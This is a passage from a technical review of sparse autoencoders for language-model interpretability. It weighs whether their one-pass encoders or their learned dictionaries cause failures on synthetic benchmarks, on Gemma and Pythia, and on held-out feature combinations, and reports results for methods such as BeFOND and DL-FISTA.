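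MP-SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on recovering the true atoms (MCC) and detecting the true features (F1). Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature scores but poor reconstruction. The ranking stayed the same when the benchmark used a deeper hierarchy, although the results in *From Flat to Hierarchical* might suggest that matching pursuit would do well there.

The clearest sign of a problem is the earlier result that MP-SAEs explained more variance, but had lower MCC and F1, when fewer dimensions made the features overlap more. This supports the explanation in *SynthSAEBench* that matching pursuit fits chance overlaps instead of finding the true features.

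A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the residual and 4,096 atoms all point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, the best-matching atom has an overlap of about 0.23 with the residual. One step of matching pursuit removes 5 per cent of the residual's squared length, and ten steps remove about 40 per cent. In 1,536 dimensions, ten steps remove only about 8 per cent. So with fewer dimensions, it is easier to explain an activation with atoms unrelated to it. A one-pass encoder is less able to fit the residual this way, because it never computes it. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features lack an atom of their own, so there is always some residual to fit.

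This gives a different reason to prefer weak encoders. Their simplicity may be a constraint that prevents overfitting, regardless of which features the model can read.

David Chanin, the first author of *SynthSAEBench*, had already found a similar pattern in MP-SAEs trained on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, and described it in the post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (December 2025). According to Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but did worse when a simple classifier had to detect concepts from a few latents. They also took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical interpretability work.

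The synthetic result looks less damaging in a later test. Vafaii and colleagues trained the same types of SAE on a variant of the benchmark in which a child's strength no longer depended on its parent's. They obtained these MCC scores for the dictionaries, averaged over three runs:

| SAE, with 4,096 latents | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
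| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Matching pursuit loses accuracy as overlap grows, but the one-pass SAEs with the best scores at 768 dimensions lose far more. Although its rising explained variance is a misleading measure of quality, matching pursuit recovers the atoms better than any of the one-pass SAEs in this comparison at 256 dimensions, where superposition is heavy. Real models may be closer to the middle column. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that 768 dimensions give about as much overlap as a billion features would in Gemma 2 2B, though nobody knows how many features that model has.

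Another result from *SynthSAEBench* suggests that the form of the encoder is not the main obstacle on these data. Logistic regression, trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, detected them with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A logistic probe computes its prediction for each feature from a single linear projection, as a one-pass encoder does. So encoder weights exist that would detect most of these features accurately, but SAE training fails to find them. However, the probes only had to detect whether a feature was present, which is easier than recovering its strength.

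### What BeFOND achieved

Vafaii and colleagues argue that inference and dictionary learning have to improve together. Their method, BeFOND, infers the probability that each latent is on by repeated explaining away, then uses these probabilities to update the dictionary. The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with up to 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens. They compared BeFOND with one-pass SAEs trained on the same data, and with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on 8 billion tokens.

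They used two kinds of test, RAVEL and sparse probing. RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. For example, an intervention might try to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the city's language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. Sparse probing selects the one or five latents that best indicate a concept, trains a classifier on them, and measures the classifier's accuracy over 113 tasks.

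| Method, with 524,288 latents | Training tokens | RAVEL | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.756 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |

BeFOND scored much higher than BatchTopK on both halves of the RAVEL score. Its interventions changed the target attribute more often (0.800 against 0.719) and left the other attributes alone more often (0.854 against 0.776). On probing, it led by only 1.5 percentage points with one latent and by almost nothing with five.

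The RAVEL result is also some evidence against the argument for weak encoders. Changing BeFOND's latents affected the model's answers more than changing the latents of one-pass SAEs did. If BeFOND's extra inference had mainly found directions that the model cannot read, the effect should have been small. RAVEL covers only a limited set of attributes, so there may still be other BeFOND latents that the model does not use.

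BeFOND also gains more from a larger dictionary. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's RAVEL score rose from 0.786 to 0.827, while BatchTopK's rose from 0.729 to 0.748. Probing accuracy with one latent rose by 1.8 points for BeFOND, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. At the smallest dictionary size, BeFOND led on RAVEL, but BatchTopK was slightly ahead on probing with five latents.

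Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND matched the single-latent probing accuracy of the Gemma Scope SAE after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion that Gemma Scope used. But BatchTopK came within a tenth of a point of the same accuracy with 50 million tokens, which suggests that most of Gemma Scope's training did not improve its scores on these benchmarks. All the new models also had an advantage because the researchers gave them activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, using statistics from 500 million tokens.

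BeFOND compares less favourably on computing time. At the largest size, it took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and BatchTopK took 70. At those rates, training on 50 million tokens takes BatchTopK just under an hour and BeFOND almost 14. In that time, BatchTopK could train on about 700 million tokens. Gemma Scope's scores suggest that the extra data would help little, but an equal-time comparison would test this directly.

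### BeFOND's inference and its learning rule

BeFOND differs from an SAE in its learning rule as well as in its inference. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly, because an atom receives a useful update only when its latent is active. For an isolated feature that is active on a fraction ρ of inputs, the error in its atom after time t shrinks as

ordinary gradient: e^(−ηρt)

natural gradient: e^(−ηt)

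where η is the learning rate. The natural gradient divides each update by how often the latent is active, so rare and common features improve at the same speed. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for whole dictionaries, provided that the codes stay fixed during the update and the model's prior correctly predicts how often latents are active, alone and in pairs.

The effect could be large. Feature frequencies in the synthetic benchmark range from 0.4 to 0.0005, so ordinary gradient descent would learn the rarest feature 800 times more slowly than the most common one. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that reduces this difference by dividing each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. In a simplified analysis of Adam, Vafaii and colleagues find that the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning is still at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or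 about 28 here.

None of this depends on per-input inference. An SAE with an ordinary encoder could use a similar rule for its decoder, and Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dario Picozzi that applies a related correction to TopK SAEs. To separate the two changes, one would want RAVEL scores for all four combinations of inference and learning rule:

| Inference | Dictionary trained with Adam | Dictionary trained with natural gradient |
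|---|---|---|
| One pass (BatchTopK) | 0.748 | no result |
| Repeated | 0.685 | 0.827 |

The model that scored 0.685, which Vafaii and colleagues call mean-field, infers probabilities by repeated updates, as BeFOND does, but learns its dictionary with Adam. It did worse than BatchTopK on both RAVEL and single-latent probing (0.751 against 0.773 on the latter), so repeated inference was not enough to beat a one-pass encoder. The comparison with BeFOND does not fully isolate the effect of how the dictionary is learned, because the two models also use different update rules for inference and different settings. The mean-field model's training also needed safeguards against instability, and its RAVEL scores varied much more between runs.

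The synthetic experiments support the same conclusion. Vafaii and colleagues compared versions of BeFOND that used natural or ordinary gradients for inference and for learning. The version with natural gradients for both reached an MCC of 0.500 after 1,000 updates. The version with natural gradients for inference but ordinary gradient descent for learning the dictionary was still below 0.500 after 100,000. Each version was tuned separately, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in the number of updates.

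Another experiment by Vafaii and colleagues gives separate evidence that explaining away matters. They kept BeFOND's learning rule but removed the interactions between latents, which lowered the MCC from 0.69 to 0.28 at 256 dimensions. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents brought it back to 0.69, while restoring only those that excite them left it at 0.28. But an SAE does better than BeFOND without interactions, because its encoder can learn weights that reduce cross-talk. BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached 0.49 and 0.56 on the same data, so explaining away probably adds less to a good SAE than this experiment suggests.

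A further complication is that the one-pass SAEs in such comparisons may be poorly tuned. Vafaii and colleagues also ran the benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. In its standard form, the JumpReLU SAE ended with about 8,100 dead latents, almost half the dictionary. They then retrained the one-pass SAEs with methods that keep latents alive, a better sparsity target and a decaying learning rate:

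| Method, with 16,384 latents | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, standard | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka, standard | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Before retuning, the two methods with repeated inference other than BeFOND seemed far better than the one-pass SAEs. After retuning, the JumpReLU SAE had a higher MCC than either method and matched the mean-field model on both F1 scores. Most of the original difference came from dead latents, which better training can fix without changing the encoder. BeFOND stayed ahead on all three scores, including the one for rare features, where its learning rule should help most.

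Inference at test time seems to matter more for interventions than for detection. When Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of inference steps on Gemma 2 2B, probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while scores on RAVEL, which tests interventions, generally kept improving. BeFOND's first step from the prior is equivalent to a one-pass encoder whose weights are scaled copies of the dictionary atoms. Once the dictionary is good, BeFOND therefore needs only a little explaining away to gain its advantage in detecting concepts.

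### Absorption and splitting

Some researchers also blame the encoder for two common defects in SAE features. In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature stays off on some inputs that have the feature because a more specific latent already represents it. For example, a latent for words that start with S might not fire on "short" because the latent for that word includes the "starts with S" direction. In feature splitting, one broad feature becomes several narrower latents.

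Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute both defects, as well as dead latents and latents that are active too often, to the shared encoder. They found that greater sparsity usually worsens several of these problems at once, and that there are trade-offs between them. Replacing the encoder partly or wholly with per-input optimisation significantly improved their measures of these defects.

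However, absorption can arise without any encoder error. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the sparsity loss while leaving reconstruction perfect. A small example shows why. Let the parent and child features have perpendicular directions p and c, and suppose that the child occurs only with its parent. An input that contains both is then

y = a·p + b·c

Now let the SAE's child atom tilt towards the parent until the angle between them is θ. The code that reconstructs y exactly gives the child latent a strength of b/sin θ and the parent latent a strength of a − b/tan θ. As long as neither is negative, their sum is

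‖s‖₁ = a + b·tan(θ/2)

This sum falls steadily as θ shrinks from 90 degrees. With a = b = 1:

| Angle between atoms | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (true atoms) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70° | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.70 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At 45 degrees, absorption is complete and the parent latent is off even though the parent feature is present. Inputs with only the parent keep the same code throughout, so the tilt doesn't increase their loss. Each small increase in tilt lowers the penalty, so gradient descent can move smoothly from the correct dictionary to the wrong one.

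A linear encoder can compute every code in the table exactly, because the two atoms are linearly independent. Absorption in this example therefore involves no amortisation gap beyond the shrinkage that the penalty favours. A better solver cannot undo the absorption, because linear independence also means that y has only one exact code once the child atom has tilted, and in the last row that code leaves the parent latent at zero. If the solver also learned the dictionary, the same penalty would still favour tilting the atom.

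Other forms of sparsity create a similar incentive. For a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent. BeFOND has no ℓ1 penalty, but its objective penalises active latents according to how improbable they are under a prior that treats latents as independent. Suppose the parent is present on 10 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent. If the prior matches these frequencies, the average penalty is 0.52 nats with separate latents. With absorption, the parent latent is active only on the 5 per cent of inputs where the parent appears without the child, and the penalty falls to 0.40 nats. Yet BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.97 on synthetic data in which two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies, so this incentive does not always lead to absorption.

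Splitting can also help regardless of how the SAE infers its codes. If a broad feature has several variants with slightly different directions, giving each variant its own atom reduces the reconstruction error and may also replace two active latents with one. The same split would help a solver with the same objective and enough spare atoms.

Changing the inference method had mixed effects in experiments by Sun and colleagues, as reported by Vafaii and colleagues. Per-input inference with ISTA increased splitting in TopK SAEs on Gemma and the number of dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia, a family of small open models. But on the smallest Pythia model they mention, which has 160 million parameters, reducing the encoder's role made interventions more selective and generally more effective.

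Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It groups closely related latents by the angles between them and uses grouped encoders instead of a single one. This takes much less computation than optimising every code separately. On Gemma, LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below a standard SAE on the same concept-detection tests.

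Matryoshka SAEs are the strongest evidence that the objective matters more than the encoder. They use an ordinary one-pass encoder, but the smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, so a general latent in that dictionary cannot rely on a specific latent outside it to supply the general direction. In the hierarchy test from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, this change was enough to prevent absorption, although it distorted the relationships between siblings.

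## When known features combine in new ways, is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

In the most direct test so far, the dictionary was the larger problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data, then tested them on familiar features in new combinations. Replacing the encoders with a solver while keeping the learned dictionaries barely improved the codes, but the same solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. The TopK SAE was an exception on small problems, where it learned good atoms but its encoder often selected the wrong ones. Nobody has tested an encoder with the true dictionary on new combinations, so the encoder's share of the failure is unknown.

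### Withholding a combination

Each activation in the test is y = Az. The columns of A are the true atoms, which point in random directions, and z has k active features with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Most experiments use k = 10 and between 50 and 10,000 features. The number of dimensions M depends on the number of features N through the compressed-sensing formula

M = 2k ln(N/k)

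Rounded up, this gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and 125 for 5,000.

Training and test inputs differ in which features occur together with feature 1:

| Data | Feature 1 | Other active features |
|---|---|---|
| Training, first kind | present | from the first half of the list |
| Training, second kind | absent | from the whole list |
| Test | present | from the second half of the list |

The SAE's training data therefore include every feature, and they include features from the second half together, but never feature 1 with any of them. After the SAE is trained, a classifier predicts from its codes whether feature 1 has a strength above 0.5. If the codes mix feature 1 with the features that usually appear alongside it, the classifier can do well in training and fail at test.

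The code's documentation page, *Data Generation*, describes a different split, in which training inputs without feature 1 also draw only on the first half of the list. Half the features would then never appear in training, and the test would mainly measure missing atoms. The published results fit the paper's description better. In one SAE, 90 per cent of the atoms lay close to their matched true atoms, which could hardly happen if half the features had never appeared.

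Two other properties of the test data affect the scores. Feature 1 is present in every test input, so half the labels are positive, compared with fewer than half in training. A classifier can lose some accuracy from that change alone. The other features in the first half of the list are never active at test. Correlation is undefined for a feature that never varies, so the MCC on new combinations can only cover feature 1 and the features in the second half.

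### The methods and what each one isolates

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods:

- **SAEs** with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or matching-pursuit encoders.
- **The frozen-dictionary swap**, with FISTA as the solver, starting from zero.
- **A warm start**, which is the same swap with FISTA starting from the encoder's code.
- **DL-FISTA**, which learns its own dictionary without an encoder.
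- **FISTA with the true dictionary**, which shows what per-input inference can achieve when the atoms are right.
- **A linear probe**, which is trained on the true strengths and predicts them from the activation by ridge regression.

DL-FISTA alternates between two steps, which the documentation page *Methods* sets out. It infers codes for all the training activations with FISTA, then refits the dictionary to those codes by least squares:

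D = YᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹

Each row of Y is an activation, and the corresponding row of Z is its code. Unlike inference with a fixed dictionary, this joint problem is not convex, so the result can depend on the dictionary's initial values.

MCC scores the final codes, so a low MCC does not show whether the encoder or the dictionary failed. An SAE may have the right atoms but activate the wrong ones, or it may have the wrong atoms and an encoder that partly compensates. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore measured the two components separately. For the dictionary, they paired each learned atom with a true one and computed the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions agree. For the encoder, they computed support precision, the share of active latents whose matched features are present, and support recall, the share of present features that the encoder finds.

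The support scores also depend partly on the dictionary, because they use the same pairing of learned and true atoms. If a learned atom's direction is far from that of every true atom, its pairing is nearly arbitrary, and even an ideal encoder would have low precision. So low precision is good evidence against an encoder only when the learned atoms are accurate.

### Replacing the encoder changes little

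The SAE encoders had MCC scores of about 0.15 to 0.4, and neither the frozen-dictionary swap nor the warm start moved the scores out of that range. DL-FISTA scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it learned a good dictionary. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and a classifier using its codes labelled about 97 per cent of the new combinations correctly.

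In a related experiment with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from a random dictionary, and its initial MCC on new combinations was 0.30. The SAEs here score between 0.15 and 0.4, so they have recovered little or nothing beyond what a random dictionary provides. They also do poorly on familiar combinations, as noted earlier, so most of the failure in this experiment was present before the combinations changed.

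A badly chosen sparsity penalty could have made the swap look worse than it was. FISTA used λ = 0.1, a thousand times the penalty weight of 0.0001 used to train the SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the swap with values of λ from 0.001 to 2. With the true dictionary, the MCC peaked at about 0.95 for λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With the SAE dictionaries, it peaked near λ = 0.5 for most SAE types. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with 5,000 features, the best λ raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4.

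"No improvement" understates that gain, which closes about a fifth of the distance between the encoder's 0.25 and the 0.95 that FISTA reaches with the true dictionary. But choosing the best λ required the true codes, which nobody has for a real model.

More training data did not help the SAEs either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the number of features at 100 and varied the number of training inputs from 100 to 100,000. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 inputs. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. If the encoders had merely needed more examples, the SAEs' scores should have moved towards DL-FISTA's.

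DL-FISTA also had an advantage in the classification task. In the same experiment, its codes gave an accuracy of 0.88 on new combinations, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. Every SAE did worse than the probe.

### Why the linear probe fails too

The probe's failure comes from the geometry of superposition, and the earlier example with three atoms 120 degrees apart is enough to reproduce it. This time, let the training data contain the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The projection

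v·y, with v = (1, 0.577)

equals the strength of feature 1 on the first pair and is never positive on the second. A probe that answers "yes" when the projection exceeds 0.5 is therefore right on every training input.

At test, feature 1 occurs with feature 3 instead. The projection now equals the strength of feature 1 minus that of feature 3. The probe still rejects every input it should, but it detects only a quarter of the inputs in which feature 1 is above 0.5, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 62.5 per cent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for a range of angles between the atoms and confirm it by simulation. They point out that if the label marked something dangerous, the probe would classify dangerous inputs as safe.

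A probe can predict one label well while recovering the full code badly. With 10,000 features, the linear probe's MCC was 0.07, yet it ranked a random positive test input above a random negative one about 93 per cent of the time. This is probably because each feature is absent from 99.9 per cent of ordinary inputs, and the probe's projection picks up cross-talk from other features on all of them. Feature 1 is always present in the test inputs, so the same amount of cross-talk harms the ranking much less.

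### The atoms point in the wrong directions

Learned atoms had about the right length but often the wrong direction. Their average cosine similarity to the true atoms ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. Rescaling the atoms, or giving them the lengths of the true ones, did not improve the MCC.

With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA learned good atoms. Their cosines with the true atoms were about 0.2 to 0.35, which is close to chance, since the best match for a true atom among 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.3.

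The encoders' choices of latents were also poor at this size. Each input contained ten features, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.002:

| SAE, 5,000 features | Active latents | Precision | Correct latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | about 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the encoder's failure to choosing the wrong support, the set of active atoms. As further evidence, they kept each SAE's support and refitted the strengths by least squares, which made the codes worse. But this test is weak for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. With 300 active atoms in 125 dimensions, infinitely many sets of strengths reproduce the activation exactly, so least squares could not find the right one even if all ten true atoms were among the 300. When the selected atoms are this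 close to random, neither the precision nor the refit can distinguish a bad encoder from a bad dictionary.

The failure at 5,000 features may also be due to having too few examples of each feature. The training set stayed at 5,000 inputs as the number of features grew, so each feature was active in about 500 inputs when there were 100 features, but in only about ten when there were 5,000. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained DL-FISTA on 100 features with only 100 inputs, each feature again appeared about ten times, and the MCC was again low, at about 0.5. They describe learning a dictionary at scale as the main open problem, but the experiment does not show whether DL-FISTA would still fail at 5,000 features with a hundred times more data. SAEs for language models train on far more examples per latent.

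### What could have spoiled the SAE dictionaries

With 100 features, the amount of data cannot explain the SAEs' failure, because DL-FISTA succeeded on the same inputs. The weak penalty in SAE training may be one cause. In the smaller problems, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of all their latents, with a precision of about 0.1, which is no better than random guessing when ten of 100 features are present.

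An SAE with 90 active latents in 47 dimensions is hardly doing sparse coding. It can reconstruct activations with almost any set of atoms, so the training data do little to favour the true ones. The test of different penalties does not address this possibility, because it changed λ only for the solver, not the SAEs. The TopK SAE, which can activate at most k latents, learned much better atoms at this size.

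Matching the sparsity is not always enough to recover the true features, though. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had one latent per feature and a target of 20 active latents. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. All four types had the right number of active latents on average, so something else about their training must explain the difference.

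The encoder may also be at fault, because its errors during training can pull the dictionary's atoms away from the true directions. In an experiment consistent with this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from the trained SAE dictionaries, again with 100 features. The TopK dictionary's MCC on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of learning, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved about 20 to 50 rounds. The dictionaries therefore improved to the same final level once per-input inference replaced the encoder during training. But DL-FISTA also replaces gradient descent with a least-squares refit and uses a different penalty, so the improvement may not come from inference.

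One-pass SAEs do not inevitably fail this way. In the experiments by Vafaii and colleagues described earlier, better training settings greatly improved a JumpReLU SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained all their SAEs with identical optimiser settings, which makes the comparison between SAE types simple but does not show how much each type's dictionary would have improved with tuning.

### TopK: a good dictionary with a poor encoder

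The encoder's errors are easiest to see in the TopK SAE with 100 features. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but its support precision was only 0.49, so about half of its ten active latents were wrong. This fits the first kind of failure described above, in which the atoms are right but the encoder activates the wrong latents.

The MCC scores support the same conclusion. FISTA with the TopK dictionary scored 0.87 on new combinations, close to DL-FISTA. The TopK SAE's own codes scored about 0.35 to 0.45, but on familiar combinations and in a different experiment, which varied the amount of training data, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the amortisation gap. Even so, it is far larger than any gain from swapping in FISTA with the ReLU or JumpReLU dictionaries.

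The paper is inconsistent about whether this exception holds at larger sizes. According to the main text, TopK's precision is 0.03 with 5,000 features, and its advantage in atom direction vanishes at scale. But two captions in the appendix report that TopK keeps a cosine above 0.9 and a precision of about 0.5 at every size. The two accounts agree on the results with 100 features.

A second group of researchers has since found the same dependence on the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept the learned dictionary frozen and replaced the encoder with 50 iterations of FISTA on synthetic data. This substantially improved MCC and usually improved reconstruction when the dictionary was accurate, but better inference could not make up for an inaccurate dictionary.

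This explains why a swap can show no gap even when the encoder is bad. When the dictionary's atoms are nearly random, an excellent solver scores about as badly as a poor encoder, so the swap can only detect encoder errors that a solver can correct using the same dictionary.

### Conflicting accounts of the same paper

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' paper exists in several versions, which disagree about the cause of the failure:

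| Version | Effect of the swap on new combinations | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, August 2026 | substantial improvement | amortisation |
| Abstract listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026 | does not close the gap | dictionary |
| Current preprint, October 2026 | does not close the gap | dictionary |

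In the proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources". They report that per-input inference helps even with a dictionary learned by an SAE, and that hybrid methods recover performance as they undo more of the amortisation. In the machine-learning conference's listing, however, they call the failure a dictionary learning challenge, "not an amortisation problem". On the public code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also attribute SAEs' failure to atoms that point in the wrong directions.

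All versions report that SAEs do badly on new combinations and that sparse coding can do well. They conflict over what happens when a solver replaces an SAE's encoder but keeps its dictionary. The proceedings abstract describes an improvement but gives no figures for it. The current preprint gives the MCC ranges quoted above, which support the dictionary explanation for every type of SAE except TopK.

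Some passages in the current preprint also fit the other explanation, that the encoder is at fault. The introduction still describes the failures of SAEs as a predictable result of replacing sparse inference with a "brittle, amortised encoder". A discussion of how recovery depends on the number of dimensions calls the encoder the bottleneck. The appendix text on larger numbers of features says that the swap and the warm start consistently improve on the SAEs, especially on new combinations, and a caption there says they close part of the gap.

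Those appendix passages concern the part of the failure that is specific to new combinations. An SAE that scores badly on all inputs may have a bad dictionary. If its score drops further when the combinations change, and the swap removes that extra drop, the encoder probably caused it. The preprint describes a persistent drop for SAEs and only a small one for DL-FISTA. But DL-FISTA has a different dictionary, so this comparison can't show whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the drop. The swap could show this, but the preprint's main text and appendix describe its effect differently.

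### The missing measurement

Separating the two causes completely takes four measurements, because both the dictionary and the inference method can vary. The MCC scores from the experiments fill three of the four cells:

| | One-pass encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learned by an SAE | 0.15–0.4 | 0.15–0.4, but 0.87 for TopK with 100 features |
| True dictionary | no result | at least 0.83 on new combinations |

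The dictionary matters a great deal when inference is good (right-hand column), and inference matters little when the dictionary is bad (top row). Neither comparison measures the encoder's own share of the failure, which is how much inference matters when the dictionary is good.

Suppose the SAE scores 0.3 with either its own encoder or FISTA, and FISTA with the true dictionary scores 0.95. If an encoder with the true dictionary would score 0.9, the dictionary accounts for nearly all of the gap. If it would score 0.3, correcting the dictionary alone would not help, and SAEs would need both a better dictionary and better inference. The swap would give the same result in both cases.

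Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an experiment that trains an encoder with the true dictionary fixed and tests it on new combinations. O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders this way and found that per-input inference did better, but they tested only on familiar data. The missing experiment would be straightforward to run by fixing the decoder at A, training only the encoder on the existing training inputs, and measuring the MCC on the existing test inputs.

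A rough calculation suggests that the missing score could be fairly high. Suppose the encoder's rows are copies of the true atoms. Each score is then the true strength plus cross-talk from the other active features, with a standard deviation of about

√((k − 1) / 3M)

because the mean square of a strength is 1/3 and the mean square of the overlap between two random atoms is 1/M. This is 0.25 for 100 features in 47 dimensions and 0.15 for 5,000 features in 125. If the cross-talk follows a normal distribution, a well-chosen offset gives an MCC of roughly 0.8 at both sizes. The atoms contain no information about which features occurred together in training, so new combinations should make little difference.

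By the same calculation, a TopK encoder with 100 features and exact copies of the true atoms would choose about six of the ten features correctly. The trained TopK SAE chose about five, which is close to that result and again suggests that its remaining errors come mostly from the encoder.

An encoder that could score 0.8 exists, but training may not find it, because training minimises error on the training combinations and the encoder can rely on regularities in them. Small examples show that this can happen. The fully supervised SAE mentioned earlier failed on a held-out pair, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues do not explain how it was supervised, so the example cannot fill the empty cell. In another toy experiment, they gave an SAE a larger encoder. It did almost perfectly on familiar combinations but still failed on new ones, so the extra capacity did not stop the encoder from overfitting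 to the training combinations.

Other work also suggests that the encoder would be at some disadvantage. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2010 result by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, who invented LISTA. They found that learning to predict sparse codes required a specialised recurrent network, even when the dictionary was known and a solver's codes were used as training targets. This supports the view that a nearly linear encoder is too simple, but the result concerns familiar data.

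*Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (2025) addresses new combinations more directly, though in computer vision rather than SAEs. It compares models that use an encoder to identify the parts of a scene with models that invert a decoder. To guarantee that an encoder works on new combinations, a designer would have to constrain it using the geometry of data that nobody has yet seen. The constraints on a decoder do not depend on that geometry, so a designer can build them in, and a gradient-based search for the code can then handle the new combinations. This argument rules out a general guarantee for encoders, but a particular encoder may still succeed. The random atoms in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data are an easy case for an encoder, because new combinations there have much the same geometry as the old ones.

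### Results on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied DL-FISTA to activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using the sparse-probing tasks of SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. On Pythia, DL-FISTA was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets.

The margins were small. DL-FISTA reached an accuracy of 95.79 per cent, compared with 95.62 per cent for probes on raw activations and 94.63 per cent for TopK SAEs. Its advantage over the probes is 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in 600. It made about a fifth fewer errors than TopK, but it changes both the dictionary and the inference method, so we can't tell from these accuracies how much each change contributed.

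These results show that dictionary learning with a solver is feasible on real activations and can produce useful codes. However, the classifiers were trained and tested on examples from the same distribution, with no combination of features held out, so their accuracies only measure performance on familiar data.

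## Why do SAE-based detectors falter on new kinds of text?

Detectors built on SAE latents often lose more accuracy on new kinds of text than simple linear probes do, but the published tests don't show how much of the loss comes from the encoder. A detector is a small classifier that takes the SAE's codes as input, so it can also fail because it relies on latents that work only on its training text. Training the SAE on text closer to the task usually helps, but this changes both the encoder and the dictionary, so the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss.

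### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as spotting spam or telling whether a headline made the front page. Most of the detectors used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For sparse probing, they used a Gemma Scope encoder to compute the code at each prompt's last token, kept the latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative prompts, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

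The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all working directly on the activations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

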